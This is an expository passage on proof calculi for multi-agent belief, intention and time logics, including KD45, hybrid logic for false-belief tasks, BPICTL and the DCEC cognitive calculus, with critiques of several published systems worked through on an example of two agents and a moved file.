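4. B_b in1 ⇒ ¬B_b ¬in1. From 3.
5. B_a B_b in1 ⇒ B_a ¬B_b ¬in1. From 4, by the belief rule for a.

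This is the tableau when read from the last line to the first. Line 5 describes w0, lines 4 and 3 describe w1, and lines 2 and 1 describe w2.

Most sequent calculi begin with one more rule, called cut, which lets one infer Γ ⇒ Δ from Γ ⇒ Δ, φ and φ, Γ ⇒ Δ. This amounts to proving φ as a lemma and then using it. But φ need not appear in the conclusion, so a program working backwards would have to guess it. Logicians therefore try to show that anything provable with cut is also provable without it.

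Introspection makes proof systems for these logics difficult to build. In the knowledge logic S5, which has axioms T and 5, the formula in2 → K_b ¬K_b ¬in2 says that if f is in folder 2, agent b knows that it doesn't know that f is not there. Assuming this of b is as doubtful as assuming axiom 5, but the formula is valid in S5 because accessibility arrows always run both ways. Suppose in2 is true at a world w and b has an arrow from w to a world v where K_b ¬in2 is true. An arrow leads back from v to w, so in2 is false at w, which is a contradiction.

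The usual S5 rule for proving a formula K_b φ allows only other formulas about b's knowledge to stand beside it. Going from w to v therefore means dropping in2, since a fact at w need not hold at v. When the argument returns to w, in2 is gone. With cut, the proof is short:

1. ⇒ K_b ¬in2, K_b ¬K_b ¬in2. By axiom 5.
2. K_b ¬in2, in2 ⇒. By axiom T.
3. in2 ⇒ K_b ¬K_b ¬in2. From 1 and 2, by cut on K_b ¬in2.

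Belief in KD45 does not have this problem, because b's arrows need not lead back to the actual world. They may still lead back to other worlds that b considers possible, so the belief rule keeps B_b φ next to φ on the right, which allows the search to open another such world when necessary. Nide and Takata's calculus has no cut rule.

A smaller difficulty remains, which is that the search may have to choose between several beliefs on the right. Suppose b believes that either f is in folder 1 or b itself believes that f is in folder 3. Then b believes one or the other:

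B_b(in1 ∨ B_b in3) ⇒ B_b in1, B_b in3

If the program works on B_b in1, both cases close at once, because in1 appears on both sides of one and B_b in3 on both sides of the other. If it picks B_b in3, the case with in1 on the left has only in3 and the two belief formulas on the right, so no formula appears on both sides. The program must therefore be able to try both. In Birštunas's version, the program marks belief formulas once it has used them and may apply the rule again only if an unmarked one remains, so the search stops by itself. A KD45 prover in the Tableau Workbench, a toolkit for building such programs, works this way.

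### Naming the worlds

Labelled calculi offer another way to handle the S5 example. They attach the name of a world to each formula, as the tableaux above did, so "w: in2" can stay on record while the search is at v. The conditions on arrows become separate rules, such as "from w → v and w → u, infer v → u".

Hybrid logic goes further and puts the names into the language. Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*, uses it to formalise how someone works out another person's false belief. A nominal is a symbol that is true at exactly one point of a model, and @_n φ means that φ is true at the point n names. Braüner lets the points be people, so B φ needs no index and means that whoever one is considering believes φ. The main rules are:

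- From n and φ, infer @_n φ.
- From n and @_n φ, infer φ.
- Suppose n, reason from n's point of view, and then bring the conclusion back.

In the last rule, only formulas such as @_n φ may be carried from one point of view to another, because their truth doesn't depend on the point of view.

Braüner's first case is the Smarties task. A child finds pencils in a tube made for Smarties, a brand of sweets, and has to say what their mother would think was in it. In another version, the child has to say what they themselves thought was in it before it was opened. His proof is the same for both versions, with the nominal standing for the mother in the first and for the earlier time in the second.

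The Sally-Anne task takes more work because time passes. Braüner adds three principles, written here with P for "sees" and Ded for "deduces":

- P φ → B φ
- Ded φ → B φ
- B φ(t) ∧ t < u ∧ ¬B ¬φ(u) → Ded φ(u)

By the last of these, a belief persists unless there is a belief to the contrary. Let in1(t) mean that f is in folder 1 at time t, with t0 before b goes offline and t1 when it returns. Agent a can then reason as follows:

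1. @_b P in1(t0). Given: b saw f in folder 1.
2. t0 < t1. Given.
3. @_b ¬B ¬in1(t1). Given: b has no belief to the contrary.
4. b. Supposed, to take b's point of view.
5. P in1(t0). From 1 and 4.
6. B in1(t0). From 5, because seeing leads to believing.
7. ¬B ¬in1(t1). From 3 and 4.
8. Ded in1(t1). From 2, 6 and 7, by persistence.
9. B in1(t1). From 8.
10. @_b B in1(t1). From 4 and 9. Agent a returns to its own point of view and drops the supposition.

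Folder 2 never appears in the proof. Braüner similarly observes that the marble's real position is irrelevant to the right answer. Another advantage is that the proof assumes only the three principles about B, so no one has to believe every consequence of their beliefs.

Line 3 seems the weakest part. Braüner assumes it because Sally was out of the room, but the rules cannot derive it. If b only seems to be offline and is reading a log, line 3 is false, and a's proof goes wrong without anything in it showing the error.

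The logic can also reproduce the younger children's answer. In Braüner's later paper, *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests* (2020), the child never changes point of view. Similarly, a could start from its own P in2(t1) and derive B in2(t1). Each step is correct, but the result is a's belief and the question was about b's. Braüner concludes that the children reason correctly but misinterpret the task.

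Braüner also proves that the basic hybrid system, without the three added principles, is complete, and that every valid formula has a proof using only parts of that formula. A program searching for a proof therefore doesn't need to guess lemmas.

### Adding desire and intention

Desire and intention need only the axioms K and D, as in Rao and Georgeff's basic logic. The rule for intention in Birštunas is correspondingly plain, and the one for desire is the same:

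From Γ ⇒ φ, infer I_b Γ ⇒ I_b φ.

Again, φ may be missing. When the search works backwards, each use of the rule removes an intention operator and adds none, so these rules can't make the search loop.

With only these axioms the three attitudes have nothing to do with each other, and b could intend something that it believes impossible. The theories of intention differ mainly in the axioms they add to link them. Besides their principles of realism and commitment, Rao and Georgeff consider the following, as listed by Meyer and colleagues:

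- I_b φ → B_b I_b φ
- Goal_b φ → B_b Goal_b φ
- I_b φ → Goal_b I_b φ
- done(e) → B_b done(e)

The last one is meant to make an agent aware of what it has just done. When there are several agents, it must be restricted to the agent's own actions. Otherwise, as soon as agent a moved f, agent b would believe that the move had happened.

A linking axiom can become a rule about arrows. For I_b φ → B_b I_b φ, the rule is that if b has a belief arrow from w to v and an intention arrow from v to u, it also has an intention arrow from w to u. The tableau for the axiom then closes:

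1. At w, I_b φ is true and B_b I_b φ is false. Assumption.
2. A belief arrow leads from w to a world v where I_b φ is false. From 1.
3. An intention arrow leads from v to a world u where φ is false. From 2.
4. An intention arrow leads from w to u. From 2 and 3, by the new rule.
5. At u, φ is true. From 1 and 4, which contradicts 3.

In a calculus without names for worlds, one has to change the belief rule so that b's intentions stay on the left of the sequent when the search moves to a belief world. After each such change, one must check again that the system doesn't need the cut rule. The system that Birštunas takes from Nide and Takata has no linking axioms. A further paper, *Deduction Systems for BDI Logics with Mental State Consistency* (Nide, Takata and Araragi, 2002), addresses consistency between the attitudes.

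### Rules for time

Write EX φ for "φ is true at some next moment", AX φ for "φ is true at every next moment", and EF φ for what Rao and Georgeff write as "optional F φ". These operators belong to CTL, a standard logic of branching time. The rule for EF unfolds it one step at a time:

EF has ↔ has ∨ EX EF has

EF has is true if b has f now or can still get it from some next moment. A tableau can keep taking the second option until it returns to an earlier situation. For belief, such a loop is harmless and becomes part of a countermodel. For EF has, it would mean that b is always about to get f and never does, so the branch doesn't satisfy the formula. The calculus therefore has to treat some loops as successful proofs, and Nide and Takata include a loop-axiom for them.

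Birštunas reports that belief loops and time loops never overlap in this calculus. When the search moves to a world that b considers possible, it discards the formulas about time that make up time loops, and when it moves to the next moment, it discards the formulas about belief. Birštunas uses this to eliminate belief loops and to check for time loops only at specially marked sequents. Rao and Georgeff had already given a complete axiom system and a tableau procedure for many-agent belief, goals and intentions in branching time.

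Because of this separation, nothing connects what b believes now with what it believes at the next moment. Even if b held a belief before it went offline, one can't derive that b still holds it when it returns. The prediction about the moved file requires an extra principle, such as Braüner's principle of persistence.

### How a completeness proof works

To prove a system sound, one checks that every axiom is true in all models and that the rules lead only from valid formulas to valid ones. Completeness is harder, since one has to show that every valid formula has a proof without knowing which proof it is. The usual argument goes the other way, and builds a countermodel for any formula φ that has no proof:

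1. Since φ has no proof, ¬φ is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it.
2. Go through all formulas in turn, adding each one if the set stays consistent and its negation if not. The result settles every formula, so it is a complete description of a world.
3. Take all such sets as the worlds of one large model, the canonical model. Agent b has an arrow from Γ to Δ if Δ contains every ψ for which B_b ψ is in Γ.
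4. Show that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to that set. This is called the truth lemma.
5. One of the worlds contains ¬φ, so φ is false there.

Step 4 mainly requires showing that if B_b ψ is not in Γ, there is an arrow for b from Γ to a world without ψ. To find such a world, we collect everything that b believes in Γ and add ¬ψ. If this set were inconsistent, finitely many of b's beliefs would imply ψ, and by necessitation and axiom K, B_b ψ would be in Γ, contrary to our assumption. The set is therefore consistent, and step 2 extends it to a world. The other axioms ensure that the arrows have the required properties. Axiom 4, for instance, makes the relation transitive, because if B_b ψ is in Γ then so is B_b B_b ψ, and ψ therefore holds in every world two arrows away.

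Asta Halkjær From, Jensen and Villadsen formalised soundness and completeness for a logic of knowledge in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. *Formalized Soundness and Completeness of Epistemic Logic* (2021) proves the truth lemma once for a general canonical model and reuses it for systems from K to S5. From's *Epistemic Logic: Completeness of Modal Logics* (2025) allows countably many agents and covers K, T, KB, K4, S4 and S5.

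The standard logic of belief, KD45, isn't on that list. The main missing piece is axiom D, which requires an arrow from every world. The conditions for the listed systems only add arrows between existing worlds. D is easy to handle by hand because it guarantees that b's beliefs in Γ are consistent, so step 2 turns them into a world for the arrow to reach. Adding D to From's work would probably be a small extension.

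### BPICTL

Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, combines CTL with belief, preference and intention in a system called BPICTL. It comes with the links that the calculus of Nide and Takata lacks. One of them connects belief with time:

B_b AX φ → B_b AX B_b φ

So if b believes that φ will be true at the next moment, it believes that it will then believe φ. Another link is that an agent intends only what it prefers, believes to be false at present, and believes it can still come about:

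I_b φ → (Pref_b φ ∧ B_b ¬φ ∧ B_b EF φ)

For intention, Cao replaces arrows with neighbourhoods. Each world has a list of sets of worlds, and b intends φ if the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list. This frees b from intending everything that follows from its intentions. One closure principle remains, for formulas that b believes to be equivalent:

(B_b(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ I_b φ) → I_b ψ

Together, these last two axioms make it impossible for anyone to intend anything. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as in1 ∧ ¬in1.

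1. I_b has. Assumption.
2. B_b ¬has. From 1, by the axiom on intention.
3. B_b(has ↔ ⊥). From 2, because b believes that both sides are false.
4. I_b ⊥. From 1 and 3, by the closure principle.
5. B_b EF ⊥. From 4, by the axiom on intention.
6. B_b ¬EF ⊥. By necessitation, because a contradiction is never true.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give b contradictory beliefs, which D forbids.

¬I_b *has* is a theorem, and by the same argument so is ¬I_b φ for any other formula φ. The example model in Cao's paper indeed contains no intentions. The closure principle should require b to believe that φ and ψ are equivalent at all times, not just now. Agent b believes it will be able to get f, so it doesn't believe that *has* is equivalent to ⊥ at all times.

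A similar condition is missing from the axioms for time. One of them is (ψ ↔ (φ ∧ EX ψ)) → (ψ → EG φ), where EG φ means that φ stays true forever on at least one path. If ψ is a tautology, this reduces to φ → EG φ, which implies that any file now in folder 1 can stay there forever. That is false if agent a is certain to move it. The corresponding axioms in the system Birštunas gives require their conditions to hold at every later moment, and adding the same requirement would repair this one.

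Cao also claims completeness for any set of premises, including infinite ones, which is too strong. The infinite set EF *has*, ¬*has*, AX ¬*has*, AX AX ¬*has* and so on is a counterexample. These formulas can't all be true together, because b would be able to get f eventually but not after any number of steps. But a proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite selection can be true if b gets f late enough, so no sound system can derive a contradiction from the whole set. In the canonical model, some world contains all these formulas, but no path from it leads to a world where *has* is true. The truth lemma fails there for EF, a case that Cao's proof doesn't write out.

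Completeness for single formulas is a weaker goal, and the usual way to prove it for logics of time is to build a finite model from parts of the formula. Cao uses such a construction to argue that BPICTL is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. The argument would have to be redone for the repaired axioms.

### How much it costs to decide

For a single agent's beliefs, a formula that isn't valid always has a small countermodel, because introspection makes the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs add nothing new. With two agents, each level of "a believes that b believes" can force the search to open several worlds, so the number of worlds can double with each level. A program can still keep its memory use moderate by exploring one branch at a time and discarding it afterwards. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1992 that validity for two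 or more agents is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be decided with memory polynomial in the length of the formula and is as hard as any problem with this property. Birštunas published a PSPACE result for many-agent KD45 in 2008.

Halpern and Moses also showed that common knowledge or common belief makes the problem EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time must grow exponentially. The operator C applies to worlds at any distance, so a short formula can describe a binary counter that increases by one with every arrow. A counter with n digits forces a branch of 2ⁿ worlds, which is too long to store in a moderate amount of memory.

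Branching time has the same effect, since "at every later moment" also covers moments arbitrarily far ahead. E. Allen Emerson and Halpern gave an exponential-time procedure for CTL in 1985. According to Birštunas, Rao and Georgeff's procedures for logics with belief, goals and intentions are no more complex than those for the logic of time they use. But Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper uses CTL*, which allows any combination of time operators along a path and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Moshe Vardi and Larry Stockmeyer proved the lower bound in 1985, and Emerson and Charanjit Jutla proved a matching upper bound in 1988.

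Adding quantifiers removes the guarantee altogether. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide validity for first-order logic, and the same is true of a logic that adds belief to it. A program can still search for proofs, and if the proof system is complete, it will eventually find a proof of any valid formula. If the formula isn't valid, the program may run forever. ShadowProver, the prover for the quantified cognitive calculi, has this limitation.

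A logic with both quantifiers and time cannot even have a complete proof system. A formula in such a logic can say that no object is marked at first, that at most one more is marked at each step, and that eventually all are marked, which is true only if there are finitely many objects. A complete proof system could therefore be used to list exactly the formulas that are valid for all finite collections of objects, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do this. Rao and Georgeff's original language has quantifiers, so the complete systems described above cover only its propositional part.

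These are worst cases for long formulas. A question about where b will look for f contains only a few operators, and complexity becomes a concern when a has to reason from everything it believes about many files and agents. Souza, Moreira and Vieira (2019), in *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic*, consider reasoning in logics of this kind generally too slow for real agents and look for fragments that are fast enough. They store an agent's beliefs and desires as ranked lists of propositional formulas and show that the lists give the same answers as a possible-worlds model. But the model covers only one agent, and the listed beliefs are about plain facts, so b could use the lists to decide what to do, but a could not use them to represent what b believes about a.

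## How does a calculus work that has inference rules and no possible worlds?

The proof systems described so far all have models behind them. The RAIR Lab at Rensselaer does without the models. It works with cognitive calculi, which are quantified logics with operators for mental states, where the inference rules alone give the operators their meaning. It turns an ordinary logical system into a cognitive calculus in three steps:

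1. Extend the language with operators for mental verbs such as knowing, believing, perceiving and communicating, and with a way to write that one can prove a formula from a set of formulas.
2. Delete the semantics. Any part of it worth keeping becomes an inference rule.
3. Add rules for the new operators, such as one that leads from "a knows φ" to "a believes φ".

The word "cognitive" refers to the mental verbs, and "calculus" to the missing semantics. In practice, though, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord drop truth conditions only for formulas about mental states, and keep the usual ones for "and", "not" and the quantifiers.

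A cognitive calculus is unusual in its notation for provability. The premises of a rule in the systems for KD45 are formulas or sequents, but in a cognitive calculus a premise can also be that a proof exists, as in "if one can prove φ from what a knows, then a knows φ". *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) mentions a more modest rule of this kind, under which an agent should believe φ if φ has a proof of fewer than k steps.

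### The language of DCEC

The most used cognitive calculus is the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC. It descends from a system built to analyse the false-belief task in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology* (Arkoudas and Bringsjord, 2008). DCEC is a sorted logic, so every term has a type, much as in a programming language. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, types of action, actions and fluents. A fluent is a condition that can change, such as f being in folder 1. Opening a folder is a type of action, while b opening it is an action, and actions count as events.

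The core of DCEC is the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events start and stop fluents. Its main expressions, with c for a fluent and e for an event, are:

- happens(e, t): e happens at time t.
- holds(c, t): c is true at time t.
- initiates(e, c, t) and terminates(e, c, t): e starts or ends c at time t.
- clipped(t1, c, t2): some event strictly between t1 and t2 ends c.

The central axiom is that a fluent, once started, lasts until something ends it:

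happens(e, t1) ∧ initiates(e, c, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬clipped(t1, c, t2) → holds(c, t2)

In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) make axioms like this one common knowledge, so every agent can use them when reasoning about the others.

The RAIR Lab does not treat beliefs as fluents, because the event calculus allows equals to replace equals inside a "belief" fluent, which brings back the problem with the knife. This gives up a convenience, since events could have started and stopped beliefs, and the theory would already have covered changes of mind. DCEC instead adds the operators P, K, B, D and I, each with an agent and a time, as in B(a, t, φ), along with C, S and O. C(t, φ) means that φ is common knowledge at time t. S(a, b, t, φ) means that a tells b that φ, and S(a, t, φ) means that a announces φ to everyone. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that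 if situation φ obtains, a ought to make χ true, where χ normally describes something a does or refrains from doing.

*Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) describes S as declarative communication, so there is no operator for asking. To request the file, b would have to tell a that b wants the file. The obligation operator includes a situation because the simpler "a ought to do χ" of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, leads to well-known contradictions.

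### The rules

The table gives the main rules of DCEC. The rule for acting is in the form used in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018).

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Knowledge closure | From K(a, t1, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t1 ≤ t2, infer K(a, t2, φ) |
| Belief closure | From B(a, t1, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t1 ≤ t2, infer B(a, t2, φ) |
| Perceiving | C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)) |
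| Knowing | C(t, K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ)) |
| Sharing | From C(t, φ), infer K(a1, t1, K(a2, t2, ... φ)) for any agents and any times from t on |
| Truth | From K(a, t, φ), infer φ |
| Saying | From S(a, b, t, φ), infer B(b, t, B(a, t, φ)) |
| Acting | From I(a, t, χ) and t < t′, infer P(a, t′, χ) |
| Duty | From B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)) |

Under the closure rules, an agent believes everything provable from its beliefs, and it keeps its beliefs over time because any φ is provable from itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call these agents idealized and think they resemble organizations and strategic actors more than ordinary people. The sign ⊢ stands for provability in the calculus itself, so agent a can apply any rule in the table when it reasons about agent b.

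Under the rules for perceiving and truth, whatever an agent perceives is true, so a faulty camera's report that places a file in the wrong folder doesn't count as perception. Bello and colleagues assume for simplicity that all agents perceive everything that happens, in which case b would know about the move. Peveler and colleagues let people perceive only nearby events and conditions. This fits the moved file better, because nothing in the store is near b while b is offline.

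The sharing rule gives nested knowledge of any depth. *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2019) starts from common knowledge that Robert sees his host display wealth, and that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy. It follows that Robert believes the host is wealthy, that the host believes Robert believes this, and that Robert believes the host believes Robert believes this. The common knowledge has to come from the premises. If a and b only see f arrive, no rule in the table makes its arrival common knowledge.

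DCEC has a few further rules, which make some basic logical steps common knowledge. One of them concerns belief at three times:

C(t, B(a, t1, φ → ψ) → (B(a, t2, φ) → B(a, t3, ψ)))

As printed, the rule has no condition on the order of the times. If b learns at noon that f is in folder 2, one could take φ → φ as the implication and derive that b already held that belief in the morning. The rule needs the condition that t3 is no earlier than t1 or t2.

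*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) lists another rule that needs care, which infers B(a, t, ψ) from B(a, t, φ) and φ → ψ. After the move, f is in folder 2, so any implication that ends in "f is in folder 2" is true. If its truth were enough for the rule, b would believe that f is in folder 2, and no agent could have a false belief. The rule is safe if φ → ψ has to be a theorem, or if a has to believe it, as in Bello and colleagues' list. Mistakes like these are easy to correct, but they matter more here than in a logic with models, because there is no separate account of belief to check the rules against.

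### The moved file, derived from rules

Suppose the user puts f in folder 1 at time 1. Agent b goes offline at time 2, agent a moves f at time 3, and b returns at time 4. Where does b believe f is at time 5? Here in1 and in2 are fluents, *put* is the user's action, and EC is the shared background, which consists of the axioms of the event calculus and the fact that *put* initiates in1.

1. P(b, 1, happens(put, 1)). Given: b saw the user put f in folder 1.
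2. K(b, 1, happens(put, 1)). From 1, by perceiving.
3. B(b, 1, happens(put, 1)). From 2, by knowing.
4. B(b, 1, EC). From the common knowledge of EC, by sharing and knowing.
5. B(b, 5, ¬clipped(1, in1, 5)). By default: nothing b believes implies that an event took f out of folder 1.
6. B(b, 5, holds(in1, 5)). From 3, 4 and 5, by belief closure, which also carries 3 and 4 forward to time 5.

Line 5 relies on persistence and is the only step that doesn't follow strictly from what b saw and the shared background. People who use the event calculus normally assume that no events have happened except those they have reason to believe in. This makes ⊢ non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion. The assumption has to be based on b's beliefs alone, because the full list of events includes the move at time 3, and line 5 would fail if that move were a premise.

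The default also must not be used in the rule for knowledge closure. Agent b knows everything that line 5 is based on, because it saw the user put f in folder 1 and EC is common knowledge. If the default counted as a proof in that rule, b would know at time 5 that f is in folder 1, and by the truth rule f would really be there. But f has been moved, so the calculus itself would become inconsistent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe ⊢ as non-monotonic and use the same sign in both closure rules, so the rules as written allow this derivation. Restricting default conclusions to belief would prevent it.

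Now a can reason about b in the same way:

1. P(a, 1, P(b, 1, happens(put, 1))). Given: a saw b watching.
2. B(a, 1, P(b, 1, happens(put, 1))). From 1, by perceiving and knowing.
3. B(a, 1, B(b, 1, happens(put, 1))). From 2, because a can apply the same two rules to b.
4. B(a, 1, B(b, 1, EC)). From the common knowledge of EC.
5. B(a, 5, B(b, 5, ¬clipped(1, in1, 5))). By default: nothing that a believes b believes implies that an event took f out of folder 1.
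6. B(a, 5, B(b, 5, holds(in1, 5))). From 3, 4 and 5, by belief closure, applied once to b's beliefs and once to a's.

Agent a knows that it moved the file, but this isn't among the beliefs that a attributes to b, so it doesn't affect line 5. Braüner's proof of the Sally-Anne task relied on a principle that beliefs persist. This proof instead relies on a principle that files stay where they are, which a assumes b knows. Like Braüner's proof, this one can go wrong. If b has secretly been reading the log, line 5 is false.

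### What b does not believe

The two proofs derive beliefs that b has. Deriving that b lacks a belief is harder. Since a file can't be in two folders at once, a can work out that b believes f is not in folder 2. In KD45, axiom D would then imply that b doesn't believe f is in folder 2. DCEC has no rule equivalent to D, and none for introspection, so a can't conclude this. The calculus allows b to believe both that f is in folder 2 and that it isn't.

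A proof by Peveler and colleagues has a gap at this point. They describe a smart room that perceives everything happening in it and tells people anything they don't know. They want to show that if a sees an event, and sees that b is not near it, then a believes that the room will tell b. They correctly derive that a believes the room believes that b did not perceive the event. But the next step requires that a believes the room believes that b does not *believe* the event happened. No rule leads from not perceiving to not believing, and someone else may already have told b. The proof needs a further default that people believe only what their evidence supports.

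### When b opens folder 2

At time 6, b opens folder 2 and sees f there. The new beliefs are straightforward:

1. P(b, 6, holds(in2, 6)). Given.
2. B(b, 6, holds(in2, 6)). From 1, by perceiving and knowing.
3. B(b, 6, ¬holds(in1, 6)). From 2, because b believes that a file is never in two folders at once.

Whether this contradicts what b believed before depends on the times inside the formulas. Belief closure carries the old belief forward as B(b, 6, holds(in1, 5)), which means that b now believes f was in folder 1 a moment ago. That is compatible with line 3. But b also had beliefs about the future. If at time 5 it was planning to fetch f from folder 1, it presumably expected f still to be there at time 6:

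4. B(b, 5, holds(in1, 6)). Derived like the earlier belief, with the default extended to time 6.
5. B(b, 6, holds(in1, 6)). From 4, by belief closure.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and b believes everything provable from its beliefs, so it now believes every formula. It will keep believing every formula, because belief closure never removes anything. The possible-worlds model had the same problem when b found folder 1 empty and was left without any arrows.

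Suppose instead that b makes the default assumption only up to the present. At time 5, it assumes that nothing took f out of folder 1 between times 1 and 5. It still holds this false belief at time 6, when it also believes that something took f out between times 1 and 6. If times are whole numbers, as in the version of the event calculus that Peveler and colleagues use, b has to conclude that the move happened at time 5, when it was back online and could have seen it. This avoids the contradiction unless b also believes that it would have noticed the move.

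Peveler and colleagues remark that because the event calculus is non-monotonic, new information can make an agent stop believing something. This is the right result, but the printed closure rule doesn't produce it, because the rule allows derivations from any set of formulas that b believed at any earlier time. To get this result, b would have to keep only what it has perceived, heard or learned as background, and rederive its default conclusions from all of that at each moment. At time 6, b would then still believe that the user put f in folder 1 at time 1, and would also believe that f is now in folder 2. From the axioms of the event calculus, it could infer that some event in between took f out of folder 1. Since b was online both before time 2 and after time 4, it could also infer that this probably happened while it was away.

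### Degrees of belief

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) also try giving beliefs different strengths in *Strength Factors*, which presents a smaller calculus with operators only for perceiving and believing. They describe it as work in progress. Its five strengths come from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and depend on which is more reasonable for an agent: believing φ, believing ¬φ, or withholding judgement.

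| Strength | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | withholding is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | believing φ is more reasonable than withholding |
| 4 | Evident | as for 3, and only certainties are more reasonable to believe |
| 5 | Certain | as for 3, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

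Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. To decide which of two formulas is more reasonable for an agent, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare their probabilities if the agent has them. If it doesn't, as is likely for a belief about someone else's beliefs, they ask which formula is easier to prove from the agent's premises. If the agent can't prove both, they compare how much it would have to change its premises to prove each one.

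They illustrate the last case with a murder. The detective knows that the owner of a gun committed the murder, and that Alice owned the gun some time before. The detective can conclude that Alice did it by assuming only that she still owned the gun, but has to assume something like a sale to conclude that Bob did it. The assumption about Alice is the smaller change, so there is some presumption that she is the murderer, which is strength 2. Agent b uses the same reasoning to believe that f is still in folder 1, so that belief presumably has strength 2 as well. Perception gives strength 5.

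A conclusion has the strength of its weakest premise, and an agent can only combine premises that are at most two levels apart. When b sees f in folder 2, its new belief has strength 5 and its old one has strength 2, so it can't combine them to derive arbitrary conclusions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the same restriction to solve the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, a rational agent is sure that some ticket will win. It also believes of each ticket that it will lose, and so seems to believe that no ticket will win. In their solution, the agent believes with strength 5 that some ticket will win and with strength 2 that none will, so it can't combine the two beliefs.

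The solution conflicts with one of the paper's theorems, which is that a belief of a higher strength is also a belief of every lower strength. The agent therefore believes with strength 2 that some ticket will win. This gives it two contradictory beliefs of strength 2, and because they are zero levels apart, the rule lets it infer anything at that strength. The same happens to agent b after it opens folder 2. A natural repair would be to let an agent reason with each belief only at its highest strength, and to have a stronger belief cancel any weaker one that contradicts it. Agent b would then keep only the belief that f is in folder 2.

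They also impose a consistency condition, under which one can derive that an agent believes φ with a given strength exactly when one can't derive that it believes ¬φ with that strength. This is too strong, because even if b has no idea whether the user kept a copy of f, b would have to believe one or the other at every strength up to certainty. It seems enough to require that an agent never believes both φ and ¬φ.

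*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* has a rule for reasoning about what would be the case if φ were true. One may set some premises aside and conclude that ψ would be true if the remaining premises are consistent with φ and, together with φ, imply ψ. Suppose b's premises are that a moved f, and that if a moved f, then f is not in folder 1. If b supposes that f is in folder 1, b can keep only the first premise and conclude that a would have moved f, or keep only the second and conclude that a would not have. The rule allows both conclusions because it doesn't specify which premises to keep. An agent that has to revise its beliefs faces the same choice. *Strength Factors* comes closer to an answer by ranking the smallest change first, but it leaves open how to measure the size of a change.

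### From obligation to intention

Agent a wants to know what b will do, as well as what b believes. But none of DCEC's rules involves the desire operator, so one can't derive b's intention to open folder 1 from its desire for f and its belief that f is in folder 1. The only rule that produces an intention starts from an obligation.

If b is a program with assigned tasks, this may be good enough. Let *open* mean that b opens folder 1 at time 6, and let *job* be O(b, 5, holds(in1, 5), open), which means that b ought to open folder 1 at time 6 if f is there at time 5. Agent a can then predict what b will do:

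1. B(a, 5, B(b, 5, holds(in1, 5))). From the proof above.
2. B(a, 5, job). Given.
3. B(a, 5, B(b, 5, job)). Given: a believes that b is aware of its job.
4. B(a, 5, K(b, 5, I(b, 5, open))). From 1, 2 and 3, by the duty rule, which a applies to b.
5. B(a, 5, I(b, 5, open)). From 4, by truth.
6. B(a, 5, open). From 5, by acting, perceiving and truth.

So a expects b to open folder 1, which is the prediction a needed. The rule also makes b aware of its own intention, since line 4 is about what b knows.

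The duty rule allows an agent to be wrong about its situation but not about its duties. Agent b is wrong about where f is, but the rule still applies because it only requires b to believe that it is in the relevant situation. The obligation, however, has to be real. Suppose the user cancelled the request for f while b was offline, and a knows this. Agent b still believes that it ought to fetch f, and will presumably look in folder 1 as before. But line 2 is no longer available, so a can't derive that b will do so. To predict the behaviour of an agent that is wrong about its duties, one would have to drop the requirement that the obligation is real. That requirement makes more sense for designing a robot than for predicting one, because a designer may not want a robot to act on duties it wrongly believes it has.

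The acting rule is even stronger. An agent that intends something will later perceive it, and whatever it perceives is true, so no intention ever fails. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that fail to carry out their intentions. In the versions where the rule covers only an agent's own actions, every attempt succeeds. The 2018 version applies to any formula, which has stranger results. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, they consider an agent that ought to save two people from a runaway trolley and believes that it ought to, and they derive that the agent intends the two people not to die. By the 2018 rule, the two people then don't die, whatever the agent does. Similarly, if b intends to have f, then b will have f. Singh's objection about Helmut Kohl and Mount Everest applies even more strongly here.

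Conflicting duties cause a different problem. Suppose a ought to tell b where f is, because b needs it, and also ought not to tell b, because the user has marked the location as confidential. If a believes that it has both duties and that the situations they depend on obtain, then by the duty rule it intends to tell b and intends not to. By the 2018 form of the acting rule, a then both tells b and doesn't tell b. This contradiction holds outside a's beliefs, so everything becomes provable, including any claim about b. Whoever specifies the agents' duties has to ensure that they never conflict in this way, or add a rule for deciding which duty gives way.

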